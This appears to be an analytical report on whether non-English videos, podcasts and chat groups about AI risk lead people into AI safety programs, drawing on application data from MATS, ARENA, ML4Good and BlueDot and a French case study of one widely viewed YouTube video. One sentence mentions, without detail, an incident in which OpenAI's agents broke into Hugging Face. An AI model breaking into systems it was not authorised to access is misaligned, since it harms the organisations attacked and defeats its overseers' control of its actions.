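# Do non-English media about AI risk bring people into safety research?

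## How people get from first hearing of AI risk to a research job

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers never intended. Much of it looks like ordinary machine-learning work. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained model's internal parts produce its behavior. Others build tests for dangerous abilities (evaluations) or design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them (control). Governance researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements. MATS's *Summer 2026* page also lists "agent foundations", a more abstract mix of mathematics and philosophy about when humans could justifiably trust an AI system.

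The AI safety field recruits mostly in English, but videos, podcasts, newsletters and chat groups about AI risk also exist in other languages. These may bring in researchers who would otherwise never have joined the field. Or they may mostly entertain and inform people who go no further, or reach future researchers who would soon have found the subject in English anyway. Telling these possibilities apart takes some knowledge of how newcomers get from first hearing of AI risk to a research job.

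### The usual route

The path to a research job begins with a first contact, the source from which a person first hears that advanced AI may be dangerous, such as a video, a lecture, a friend or a news story. People who stay interested start to read, and the best-known places to read about AI risk are in English. LessWrong is a discussion forum about reasoning and AI where both researchers and amateurs post their work. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money and counts AI risk among its main concerns. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, publishes a podcast and runs a job board.

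Some newcomers join a city, university or national group that runs meetings, courses or chats. Others take introductory courses online. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact runs the best-known ones, which have set readings and small discussion groups.

A bootcamp requires more commitment, with one or more weeks of full-time, in-person study. ML4Good, which began in France in 2022, runs camps of eight to ten days for about 20 people at a time and charges no tuition. Carolina Oliveira, then on its staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview before July 2025 that the founder had also tried hackathons, online courses and talks, and had found the bootcamp the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time. She was not there at the beginning and gave no figures for the comparison, so this is only an organizer's testimony. ARENA, in London, lasts four to five weeks and is much more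 technical. Its participants write code every day, working on interpretability, evaluations and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired behavior). AI Safety Camp falls between a course and a fellowship. Small teams work online and part-time for some months on a project led by a more experienced person.

The next step is a fellowship, in which people do research under supervision. MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, takes about 120 fellows for roughly 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and gives each a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind or from a smaller research group. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. MATS (2026) says in a post for prospective applicants that about three quarters of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months, and that approximately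 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. The 80% figure is probably too high if it comes from voluntary surveys. An alumni survey in late 2025 drew 123 answers, mostly from engaged and successful former fellows, according to the analysis discussed below.

The programs assume roughly this order, though nobody enforces it. MATS says its ideal applicant knows the field as well as someone who has finished a BlueDot course. ARENA, in its report on the January and February 2026 round, calls itself "not a true entry-level AI safety programme" and selects people who already have a strong interest in the subject. In its summer 2026 call, ML4Good says its alumni have gone on to places including MATS, the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and CeSIA, a French AI safety center.

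People sometimes skip steps or take them in reverse order. Three of ARENA's 29 participants in early 2026 were already AI safety researchers. MATS requires no earlier experience in the field, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. A long list of earlier courses and programs also doesn't seem to help applicants much. In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of earlier involvement that an applicant ticked barely predicted whether a research team would want them, scoring 0.525 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. A fault in the form swapped two panels, so the details of which courses applicants had taken are unreliable for everyone who did not tick both "research program" and "structured course".

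### How many get through

Each of these programs turns away most of the people who apply.

| Program and round | Applications | Places or offers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, typical round as of 2025 | 130–150 | about 20 places | 13–15% |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | about 370 | 30 places | about 8% |
| MATS 10.0, summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

ML4Good reads written applications and then interviews about 40 people for about 15 minutes each. Oliveira told Gaspar that the interviewers care about motivation and plans even more than technical background, and that ML4Good added the interview because applicants could now use a language model to fake motivation in the written application. ARENA relies on a coding test and an interview. It chose 34 people from the 2026 pool, but nine could not come, so it added four people it had liked in earlier rounds.

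MATS's own page for the summer 2026 cohort gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors but no count of applications. The count comes from MATS (2026), a separate website of 31 statistical analyses that doesn't name its publisher. Whoever wrote it had MATS's internal application records for five cohorts and was using them to plan the next selection round. One page, MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, credits a "Sanyu" with spotting the fault in the form, and MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes the program manager who runs the fellowship's applications. The site is therefore very probably the work of MATS staff or someone working for them, though nothing on it confirms this.

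MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants in that round passed a first screen by a language model. They were then scored on their research and technical skills, which cut the field to 804. These applicants applied to particular mentors, who put 189 of them on their ranked lists. Offers went to 126, and 63 went on a waiting list. The applicant pool has also grown, though unevenly. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 completed applications for cohort 6.0, 878 for the next cohort and 2,210 for cohort 10.0 (including seven duplicates).

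An extra applicant recruited through a video or podcast rarely means an extra person in a bootcamp, fellowship or research job. At the 2026 rate, a hundred additional applicants of average strength would receive fewer than six offers from MATS, and since places are limited, those offers would largely come at the expense of other applicants. Strong applicants from a new audience could still matter, though. Mentors' ratings of MATS fellows barely moved over four cohorts while the selection process changed, and the MATS analysis concludes from this that the quality of a cohort depends more on who applies than on how the program chooses. New audiences could also help ML4Good, which has trouble reaching motivated people outside its existing circle.

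Getting in can also take several years and several rejections after the video that first interested someone. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, mostly because more of them cleared the early stages. MATS does not yet know how much of that gap comes from applicants improving and how much from more determined people being the ones who reapply.

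### English from the bootcamp onward

ML4Good is one of the most regional of these programs, but it teaches in English wherever it holds its camps. It wants each camp to serve the surrounding region, partly to build local connections, according to its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form. In spring 2025 it asked applicants to choose a cohort according to where they lived, and told them on the same form that "the course and the interactions will be in English." For spring 2026 it announced camps in South Africa, Canada, Western Europe and Central Europe, all in English. Three of the four camps in its next call were in France, and it teaches those in English too.

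ARENA and MATS are based in London and Berkeley, but both are quite international. ARENA's early 2026 group included people from Russia, Turkey, Argentina and Poland, and roughly half of MATS fellows come from abroad.

National-language media can help only in the early part of the route, before competitive selection starts. A Polish podcast can introduce a listener to the idea that AI may be dangerous, and a Polish chat group can keep that listener interested, explain the arguments and share a bootcamp announcement. But at the bootcamp, the listener has to read papers, discuss them and write code with others in English.

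There is an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to show that they matter. Everyone who gets into one of these programs knows English well enough to have read LessWrong instead. For entrants, then, a national-language video can hardly have removed a language barrier. If it made a difference, it did so in some other way: the person came across it when they would not have come across an English one, or trusted the presenter more, or found other people nearby who cared about the same thing. Those are perfectly plausible mechanisms, but they are harder to demonstrate than a simple inability to read the alternative. (Viewers whose English is weak may still go on to useful work, in a national ministry for example. They will not show up in the records of ARENA or MATS.)

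### First contact and last step

Suppose a student in São Paulo watches a Portuguese video about AI risk. Over the next year she reads LessWrong, takes a BlueDot course and sees a call for applications to ML4Good on the EA Forum. Under "How did you hear about us?" on the application form, she truthfully writes "the EA Forum", so her answer leaves no record of the video.

She named the last step, the source that told her about the particular program she applied to, whereas her first contact was the video. A program deciding where to advertise has good reason to ask about the last step. But this is the wrong question for judging media that reach people early, and it will nearly always favor English sources, because programs post their announcements there. ARENA deliberately advertised its early 2026 round in what it calls "relatively narrow channels" (the 80,000 Hours job board, the AI safety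 community's Slack channels and ARENA's own mailing list) to reach people who already knew something about the subject. Participants in such a round will presumably name one of those channels, however they first heard of AI risk. For someone who applies a second time, the last step may just be the previous rejection.

First contact is hard to measure because people may not remember it. Someone who half-watched a video at seventeen may forget it and name the book that convinced them at twenty. The first contact may also have had little influence. The student in São Paulo, for example, might have been unmoved by the video and changed her plans only because of the course.

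### Reach, first contact and counterfactual entry

People who say that national-language media "work" can mean any of three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The weakest claim is that the media reach people. Audience figures such as views, subscribers, downloads or chat group members are enough to support it, preferably with the audience's country and some sign of how long people stayed. These figures are easy to get but almost useless for estimating recruitment. A video with a million views could have ten viewers who later join a bootcamp, half an ML4Good cohort, if the rate is one in 100,000, or just one if the rate is one in a million.

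A stronger claim is that non-English media gave some entrants their first contact with AI risk. Evidence for this has to come from the entrants rather than the audience. Researchers would need to ask people who have joined a program where they first heard of AI risk, separately from how they heard of the program, and record the answers in enough detail to show the language. "YouTube" is not enough, because it has channels in English and other languages. They would also need to record how many people they asked. Five people who name a French video are 25% of a group of 20 but 1% of a group of 500, and either share means something different if half the group grew up speaking French.

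The strongest claim is that some people would not have entered the field, or would have entered later, without the source. Even a perfect record of first contacts cannot establish this, because someone who first met the idea in a Portuguese video in March might otherwise have met it in an English article in June. Supporting the claim requires comparing similar groups of people who did and did not come across the source or, at the least, asking entrants to estimate carefully what they would have done without it. This claim matters most to funders, who pay for researchers the field would not otherwise have had.

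## What applicants say when programs ask how they heard

Several AI safety programs ask applicants how they heard about them. The answers are the closest thing to a count of where entrants come from. Few programs publish the answers, though, and those that are published depend a lot on how the program worded the question, whom it asked and where it had advertised.

### One applicant, several forms

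Suppose Jana, a physics student in Prague, watches a Czech video about AI risk in March and joins the Czech chat group linked underneath it. People in the group keep posting links to LessWrong, so she spends the summer reading it. In October she sees a bootcamp on the 80,000 Hours job board and applies. The form asks how she heard about the bootcamp and lets her choose one answer from a list, and she ticks "job board".

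Like the student in São Paulo, Jana correctly named her last step before applying, so anyone who counts the ticked boxes will attribute her application to an English-language source.

If the form allowed several answers, an applicant who first heard about AI risk in a non-English video might tick "job board", "LessWrong" and "YouTube". Her answers would show that she had watched a video, but not its language or whether it came first, so an analyst could easily suppose that she had found LessWrong first and looked for videos afterwards.

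A blank box would let an applicant write "a Czech YouTube channel, then 80,000 Hours", or just "online". BlueDot Impact had this trouble in 2024, when many applicants to its courses wrote only that they had come from LinkedIn, which could mean a paid advert, a friend's post or a private message. *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?* (Jones, 2024) reports that BlueDot wrote to 125 of these applicants to ask, and 51 replied. Of those, 15 had seen an advert or a post from BlueDot's own course accounts, 26 had seen a post by somebody else, 6 gave other answers and 4 couldn't remember.

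Jones concluded that BlueDot could attribute at least 32% of such applications to its advertising. That is 15 of the 47 people who remembered, but "at least" is too strong because another 78 people either didn't reply or couldn't remember. The share could be anywhere from 12%, if none of them had seen an advert, to 74%, if all of them had. Still, one extra question made a useless category fairly informative. A program could likewise ask everyone who answers "YouTube" for the name of the channel, which would usually reveal the language too.

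Free-text answers are also harder to analyze. MATS let applicants for summer 2026 describe in their own words how long they had been involved in AI safety. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* used a script that converted the answers into years and discarded any answer longer than 80 characters. This produced a usable figure for only 1,235 of 2,203 applicants. Some of the others presumably left the question blank, but the length limit also excluded the applicants who had given the fullest answers.

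Whether a program reports on everyone who applied or only on those it admitted also matters, because a survey of participants will miss Jana if the bootcamp rejects her. Applicants also have a reason to give answers that look good. MATS uses applicants' earlier involvement as one sign of whether they are working on AI safety for the right reasons. An applicant who suspects this will probably mention LessWrong before a Czech chat group, even if the chat group mattered more.

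### BlueDot's breakdown by source

The most detailed published figures come from *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024), an internal review that BlueDot made public. On the application form for its March 2024 AI alignment course, BlueDot asked people where they had heard about the course, and staff sorted the answers into what Jones calls rough categories. Jones had hoped to use the data to decide how much to spend on adverts, but says they were not good enough for that.

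About 51% of applicants and 60% of those accepted came on someone's recommendation. Of all accepted participants, 20% heard through the effective altruism community, another 20% through "generic referrals" and 15% through 80,000 Hours' website or career advisers. A further 5% came from five sources combined: MATS; the governance research center GovAI; the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers; and the YouTube channels of Rational Animations, which makes animated films, and Rob Miles, who explains AI safety. Web searches brought in 8%.

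Both video makers work in English and are among the best known on the subject, yet at most 5% of accepted participants named either of them. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that videos recruit researchers, but the question covered only the last step, how participants heard about the course. Someone who discovered AI risk through Rob Miles and later heard about BlueDot from a friend would count as a generic referral.

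The same goes for national-language media, and the loss could be large. The "effective altruism community" and "generic referrals" categories make up 40% of accepted participants. Someone referred by a Czech-speaking effective altruism group in Prague would fall into the first category, and Jana would fall into the second if a friend from her chat group had sent her the link.

Jones also compared how people from different sources fared.

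| Source named by the applicant | Accepted | Dropped out | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | not given | 30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | not given | 16% |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 9% | some, share not given |
| LinkedIn adverts | 14% | 33% | none |
| Web search | not given | 7% | not given |

The average drop-out rate was 17%, and roughly one participant in eight submitted a high-quality project. When BlueDot judges applications, it does not consider how applicants heard about the program unless they mention it in one of the main answers. Jones thinks LessWrong and 80,000 Hours readers did well because they already shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had worked out how they might contribute.

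At these acceptance rates, if LessWrong and Rational Animations each sent 100 applicants, 63 from LessWrong would get in and 15 from Rational Animations. A survey of participants would then make LessWrong look about four times as important as Rational Animations, even though both sent the same number of applicants. A popular video in Czech or Portuguese probably resembles Rational Animations more than LessWrong, since it reaches a broad audience with little background, so surveys of participants would understate how many people it prompts to apply. For a funder who only wants people who get in, the participant figures are the right ones.

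People who have done their reading in another language may face a further disadvantage. Jones noticed that strong participants wrote clearly, and he planned to use writing quality to decide borderline cases in the next round. The applications are in English, but he doesn't discuss whether judging writing quality would count against people who write English as a second language, and BlueDot published no figures that would show whether it does.

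### Two rougher estimates

The Long-Term Future Fund gives grants for work on catastrophic risks, mainly from AI and pandemics. In a public question-and-answer session, *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023), calebp described how applicants find the fund, based on "a brief look" at the answers from the top 200 or so applications. He estimated that 50–60% came through the effective altruism community, 10–15% through programs such as MATS, and 5–10% from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours combined. Another 5–10% came through recommendations from experienced members, and 5–10% through the fund's own outreach.

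These are one grantmaker's impressions, and he described them as approximate. He didn't explain what "top" meant. If it meant the highest-rated applications, the figures don't describe the fund's applicants in general. The largest category again combines sources that should be separate here. It covers the EA Forum, local groups, events and personal connections, so it would include both a post on an English forum and a conversation in Czech at a meeting in Prague.

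The estimate also depends on who applies. Linch, another of the fund's grantmakers, wrote in the same session that the fund had not received many relevant applications from developing countries, and that it would be good to see more from outside the English-speaking world and Western Europe. If few people apply from a country, few can name its media as how they heard about the fund, regardless of how those media affect their audience.

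The other estimate is the only one in which a video maker looks really important. In early 2021 AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people enter the field, ran an open survey about what was holding them back. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a later post that reused the data, counts 89 respondents from industry and 31 from academia who answered the question of what would help them. The survey's organizer commented that about half the respondents came from Rob Miles's audience and that most were new to AI Safety Support, which had spread the survey as widely as it could. This corrected the post, which had originally described them as people the organization had already worked with.

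The organizer estimated this from the timing of the replies. If Miles mentions a survey on Tuesday and many answers arrive on Wednesday, he is the obvious explanation. The method is sensible and can count people who would have forgotten to mention him. But it works best when nothing else is bringing in replies, and the organizer was circulating this survey in as many places as they could find. Nobody published the daily counts, so others can't check the estimate.

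These people were also much less far along than BlueDot participants. AI Safety Support published some of their answers about what help they wanted, including a suggested reading list and "I want to know how to get into AI safety". The organizer recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% had asked for help they didn't know already existed. A video may well interest people who then never learn that there is a program to apply to, and application forms won't record them.

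### Where programs advertise

Applicants who answer with the last step that led them to a program can only name a channel that mentioned it. People who applied to ARENA in early 2026, for instance, could mostly have named only the few narrow channels where it had chosen to advertise. A Czech podcast could have introduced a dozen of them to AI risk, but it could not have been anyone's last step unless somebody had passed on the call for applications in Czech.

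MATS advertised more broadly for its summer 2023 cohort. It posted on Twitter, was mentioned on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, and put more effort into advertising to AI safety student groups. In a comment written while applications were still open, MATS said it had expected average applicant quality to fall somewhat, but had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants" from Twitter or Miles's channels. It gave no numbers, and a few dozen extra applicants would not have counted as a massive influx. More may also have come later, since people often apply just before a deadline.

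The lack of an obvious surge at MATS looks odd next to the 2021 survey, where the same presenter brought in perhaps half the respondents. The most likely reason is that answering a survey takes a few minutes, whereas applying to MATS means competing for a full-time research post. If so, a video's audience contains many curious people but few who are ready to apply, which would also fit BlueDot's low acceptance rate for applicants from Rational Animations. However, the two cases are two years apart, and the mentions may have been quite different.

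The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which runs a summer research fellowship, reported that personal connections and effective altruism sources produced the most referrals, even though it had tried quite hard to promote the program. "A friend told me" is probably the least informative answer about the role of non-English media, since friends may talk in any language they share.

News events can obscure a channel's effect on applications. Kairos, which runs SPAR, a research program that pairs newcomers with mentors, reported in 2026 that applications had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many people said that recent events had triggered their interest, such as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos or the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. These answers identify an event but not the medium. Someone in Jakarta who read about Hugging Face in an Indonesian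 newspaper and someone in Boston who read about it on LessWrong could give the same answer. The surge also makes it much harder to infer a channel's influence from timing, because applications would have risen after any video published that summer.

### Country, but not language

Several programs record where people live. On its 2026 application form, ML4Good asks applicants which country or countries they are based in and how they found out about the program, with twelve options and a space for other answers. It could therefore count how many applicants in each country chose each option. That count would be the best evidence available if a national-language channel had its own option, or if enough applicants wrote it in. ML4Good does not appear to have published such a count.

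BlueDot also has country data, which Jones used to compare participants by national income. He found that 94% of strong participants came from countries with an average GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the others. France, Japan and the United States are all above that threshold, so the comparison doesn't show whether language matters. ARENA listed where its early 2026 participants came from, but not how many came from each place.

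MATS's two statistical analyses of its applicants don't break them down by how they heard about the program, by country or by language. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* tracks gender and race. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* tracks the number of applicants, their education and whether they were still enrolled as students.

An applicant's country is a poor guide to the language of the media they follow. A student in Prague may watch everything in English, and a Czech speaker in London may follow a Czech podcast. If most educated people in a country read English, a high number of applicants from there could reflect good local media or a large readership for English-language sites like LessWrong.

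Leaf, a program for teenagers, asked the students it had selected how much contact they had had in the previous three months with 80,000 Hours, the blog Astral Codex Ten, the youth program Non-Trivial or effective altruism. Half reported none, and only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours on sources like these. This is close to the right question, because it covers earlier exposure over a definite period, separately from how students found Leaf. But every source listed works mainly in English. Leaf received applications from more than 90 countries, and a Brazilian teenager who had spent those three months watching Portuguese videos about AI risk could truthfully have reported no exposure.

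### What twenty answers can and cannot show

Even with perfect questions, most of these programs are too small for one round to show much. Suppose 14 of 140 applicants to an ML4Good camp say they first heard of AI risk from a national-language source, as do 2 of the 20 participants. Both shares are 10%, but the participants' share is much less precise because it comes from only 20 people.

A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea. It treats the people who answered as a random draw from a larger stream of similar people, and shows which true shares fit reasonably well with the number observed. The textbook formula takes the observed share p and the number of answers n and computes p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 2 out of 20 this gives a range from −3% to 23%, which is absurd, since a share cannot be negative. Wilson's formula behaves better with small numbers:

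(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The confidence interval is about 6% to 16% for 14 out of 140, and about 3% to 30% for 2 out of 20. So based on the camp's figures, national-language media could hardly matter, or they could introduce almost a third of participants to the subject. Even if none of the 20 had named such a source, the true share could still be as high as 16%.

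Comparing groups takes even more people. To have an 80% chance (the usual convention) of telling a true share of 10% from one of 20%, a program needs about 200 answers in each group. If ML4Good asks only participants, it would need about ten camps before a new video and ten after it. If it asks applicants, three rounds before and three after would give over 400 answers in each group, which is more than enough.

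The same caution applies to BlueDot's figures. Jones reports that 45% of participants referred by Rational Animations were highly engaged, the highest rate of any source, compared with about 30% overall. He doesn't say how many people that was. The smallest group consistent with both the 45% and their 9% drop-out rate is 11 people, of whom 5 were highly engaged and 1 dropped out. If there were only 11, the 95% confidence interval for the engagement rate runs from about 21% to 72%, so they may have been no more engaged than other participants.

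These calculations don't account for bias. If the people most influenced by a Czech video are the least likely to mention it, even a thousand answers will give a precise but wrong figure.

### A better set of questions

The EA Survey, which polls people in the effective altruism movement, asks where they first heard of it, so a first-contact question is hardly an innovation. A program that wanted to measure the role of national-language media could add six questions to its application form:

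1. Where did you first come across the idea that advanced AI might be seriously dangerous? Please name the video, podcast, article, person or event, and the year. "I can't remember" is a perfectly good answer.
2. What language was that in?
3. In the three months before you applied, what did you read, watch or take part in to learn more about AI safety? Name up to five things, with the language of each and a rough number of hours.
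4. Where did you first learn about this program, and in what language?
5. Have you applied to us before? If so, answer question 4 for your first application.
6. Which country do you live in, and in which languages can you comfortably follow a technical talk?

The first question covers first contact, the third covers preparation, and the fourth covers the last step. The fifth is for returning applicants, who might otherwise name MATS itself as the place they heard about it. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* puts them at about a quarter of the pool. The last question allows a fair comparison, since the share of all applicants who came through Czech media means little when most of them don't speak Czech.

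Asking for names instead of categories makes more work for staff, but they can look up the language of a named channel if the applicant leaves it out. ARENA has a workable method for handling open answers in its own surveys. Its staff pick out recurring themes and count how many participants mention each, so one person can count toward several themes but only once toward each.

Programs should ideally ask every applicant these questions and hide the answers from whoever reads the applications. BlueDot promised the people in its LinkedIn study that their replies would not affect its decision, and programs could promise the same. Staff could later record who got in and calculate an acceptance rate for each language without a second survey. A camp of 20 would probably have to combine several rounds before publishing the results, because if a table listed only one Czech speaker, everyone at the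 camp would know who it was.

On this form, Jana would name a Czech video as her first contact. She would list perhaps 15 hours in a Czech chat group and 60 on LessWrong under preparation, and she would still give the job board as her last step. Her answers could not show whether she would have found LessWrong that summer without the video, but the program would at least know that she had watched it.

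## The French evidence: a widely watched video and a bootcamp network

France should be the easiest place to see whether a non-English video leads people into AI safety. A French YouTube video about AI risk has drawn more than four million views, and France also has its own bootcamp, university courses and regular meetings for people who want to go further. Some of the same people worked on both the video and the bootcamp, so they had a good chance of noticing viewers who went on to join the bootcamp.

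### The video and the advice behind it

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which started in Paris in March 2024, teaches students, tests AI safeguards and advises governments. It also helps YouTubers who want to cover AI risk. In its first year, it advised, worked with or gave interviews to nine French YouTubers.

A YouTuber called Ego made by far the most successful of these videos. CeSIA's staff spent about 20 hours checking facts, refining the argument, suggesting angles and steering the video away from a message so gloomy that viewers might feel powerless. The video passed three million views in a month and four million in its first months. CeSIA gave this account on Manifund, a website where charitable projects look for donors, when it asked for up to $36,000 to do more of this work.

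The first YouTuber CeSIA advised was IA Mania, whose earlier videos had leaned toward speeding up AI development. CeSIA spent about 10 hours on the video, which got 25,000 views. Ego's video got 160 times as many views with twice as much advice. The advice can hardly explain that gap, most of which presumably comes from the size of each YouTuber's existing audience, plus some luck, which CeSIA acknowledges in Ego's case. Ego might also have made a similar video without any help.

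When the video had three million views, CeSIA calculated that it had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users. This counts every view as a different person in France, but some people watch a video more than once, and many French speakers live in Belgium, Switzerland, Canada and Africa. Even half that figure would be a very large audience for this subject.

CeSIA made these videos to inform the public, not to recruit researchers. It argues in the proposal that the field already produces plenty of knowledge about AI risk, but that too little of it reaches the public, which holds back policy. The video could therefore have achieved CeSIA's goal without bringing anyone into research.

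### What people noticed afterwards

In a comment under CeSIA's proposal, Clément Dumas wrote that many of his relatives had asked him about the video. He added that when he gave a talk on AI safety at his university, many of the students had already seen the video and knew the basics of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

This is good evidence of reach, and better than the view count, because it shows that the video had been seen by university students, the group that French bootcamps originally drew on. Dumas had no obvious reason to invent the detail, although he was supporting a request for money. But he didn't say how many students he meant or whether they had first heard of AI risk from the video. Students who attend a talk on AI safety are also more likely than others to have watched a video about it.

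The video may have brought some of them to the talk, which would be a step toward the field, or they may have watched it because they were already interested. Either way, attending a talk doesn't make someone an entrant, so Dumas's comment doesn't show that the video was any entrant's first contact, let alone that it led anyone to enter the field who otherwise wouldn't have.

After the video came out, TF1, France's main television channel, asked CeSIA for an internal presentation, and a company that makes television documentaries also got in touch. Both contacts are further evidence of the video's reach, including among people who could bring the topic to a larger audience. A documentary might give thousands more people their first contact with AI risk, but it is still unknown whether any of them would go on to join a program.

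Another commenter, Carolina Oliveira, noted that the video had more than 300,000 likes, or about 7.6% of its views. She put the average for MrBeast, one of YouTube's biggest stars, at about 3.4%. Viewers evidently thought well of the video. She also looked forward to seeing the "results of the awareness". She is presumably the Oliveira who worked at ML4Good, in which case she would have been among the first to see new applicants and was still waiting for them.

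### The bootcamp came first

ML4Good is older than both CeSIA and the video. It began in 2022 as a project of EffiSciences, a French nonprofit that tries to direct scientific research toward urgent problems, including AI risk, biological risks and climate change. Oliveira's account of how the founder tried several formats and settled on the bootcamp was secondhand, but EffiSciences also published its own results from the first year's activities in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet.

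| Activity | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two ML4Good bootcamps | 36 | 16 highly involved |
| Three university courses | 40 | 5 looking to train further, 2 due to teach the course |
| Two educational hackathons | 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact |
| Three one-day courses | 45 | not given |

The bootcamps had far better results than the other events. Of their participants, 44% became highly involved, compared with 2% at the hackathons, and only about 4% of the people at the talks stayed in contact. The comparison overstates the bootcamps' effect, since anyone willing to give up ten days is already more committed than someone who attends a lecture. EffiSciences also regarded its one-day courses as a good way to find people for the camps, so an earlier event may account for some of a bootcamp's success.

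"Highly involved" is also a fairly loose category. It covers people who joined MATS or took internships in AI safety, as well as people who were studying the subject, writing blog posts or helping to run courses. To allow for this, EffiSciences estimated how much full-time work people would do on AI safety in the coming months because of each activity. The two bootcamps accounted for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time workers, or 3.7 per camp. Across all its activities, EffiSciences counted 43 highly engaged people, apparently including its own founders and volunteers, who together did the work of 23 full-time people.

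These are the organizers' estimates of their own impact, but unlike view counts and likes, they address whether people would have entered the field anyway. The organizers also admit to failures. Dana and colleagues write that the talks were "not very successful" at getting students interested and that one-to-one contact seems necessary. Four self-study groups mostly fell apart once participants were left to themselves, and the hackathons took too much time and money for what they achieved.

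Staying in contact with people who watch a YouTube video is even harder than with people who attend a talk, where the speaker can answer questions, invite them for a drink afterwards and take down their email addresses. If EffiSciences kept in touch with only about 10 of 250 people it had met in person, the share of a video's viewers who ever contact anyone is almost certainly tiny. Students who have seen a good video may get more out of a talk, as Dumas's experience hints, but EffiSciences' figures are no evidence either way because they predate Ego's video.

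When Dana and colleagues wrote their post in 2023, EffiSciences had discussed its general approach in several French media outlets but had not yet had a chance to talk about AI risk in any detail, which it planned to do the following year. So the first 36 bootcamp participants, and the people who came through courses and hackathons, were not brought in by Ego or by CeSIA's work with YouTubers.

The bootcamps did benefit from people who taught in French. EffiSciences published French slides and videos of its one-day course and recruited in some of France's top research universities. A student could go from a lecture at the École normale supérieure in Paris to a bootcamp without first finding LessWrong. This is an argument for local groups and university courses in the national language. They are easy to confuse with videos and podcasts because the same organizations often run all of them.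 CeSIA's university lectures are now on YouTube in French too, so someone who liked Ego's video could watch many more hours of material before having to switch to English.

### A recruiting problem that outlasted the video

ML4Good has since become much less French. Dana and colleagues were already recommending English-language camps open to candidates from abroad, because the strength of the international applicants had impressed them. By 2025 the camps had spread to Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil, Colombia and Italy, according to ML4Good's *ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*. CeSIA puts the total at 250 students a year, which fits the 12 camps ML4Good planned for 2025.

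Even the camps held in France no longer provide much evidence about French recruits. For instance, an Indian project manager living in Germany found the Lyon camp on the 80,000 Hours job board, according to *Experience report ML4Good AI Governance Bootcamp Lyon May*.

Running more camps requires more applicants, and Oliveira told Gaspar in 2025 that finding them was "a huge pain point". ML4Good wanted to reach motivated people outside its "existing bubble" but didn't know where to find them or what to say to them.

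By then Ego's video had millions of views. ML4Good's founder was running CeSIA, so the two organizations were closely connected. If the video had been bringing many capable outsiders to the bootcamp, Oliveira would have had good reason to say so when Gaspar asked about her difficulties, but she did not mention it.

Her silence is only weak evidence, though. She was recruiting for a dozen camps in several countries, and a French video would not help fill a camp in Colombia. Ten good applicants from France would have been welcome but would not have solved her problem. Some viewers may also have needed another year or two to be ready to apply.

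ML4Good's founder, Segerie, makes a much more optimistic claim. He writes in his 2026 CV that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, and that alumni now work at places including the EU AI Office, MATS and the French AI company Mistral. He also says that others have repeated the bootcamp more than 20 times.

Twenty camps of 20 people would have 400 participants. If 44% of them became highly involved, as in the first two camps, that would be about 180 people. Further camps and CeSIA's courses could bring the total into the hundreds, but a career change is a stricter test than being highly involved. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show whether media played a part, because Segerie doesn't break the number down by how people first heard of AI risk.

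### One applicant per 29,000 views

It is tempting to think that four million views must have brought in somebody. They probably did, but the number itself can't confirm it. Suppose that all 140 or so applicants in a typical ML4Good round had come because of Ego's video:

4,000,000 views ÷ 140 applicants ≈ 29,000 views per applicant

If only one in 29,000 views had led to an application, the video would have filled an entire round by itself, which would have been a major success for ML4Good. The view count can't show whether this happened, because it would be the same if the video had led nobody to apply.

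Counting applications would reveal the video's effect only if it were large. If a round brings in 140 applications on average and people decide independently whether to apply, chance alone would move the total by up to about 23 in either direction in 95% of rounds (1.96 × √140). In practice the total varies more, because it also depends on the region and on whether students can get time off. Twenty additional applicants, or one per 200,000 views, could easily go unnoticed, especially if they applied over several rounds.

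Still, twenty applicants would be worth knowing about. At ML4Good's usual acceptance rate, about three of them would get places, and one or two might become highly involved if they did as well as participants in the first camps. The net gain would be smaller, because three other applicants would lose their places. One or two people might still be a respectable result for a video that millions watched, and the only way to identify them is to ask them.

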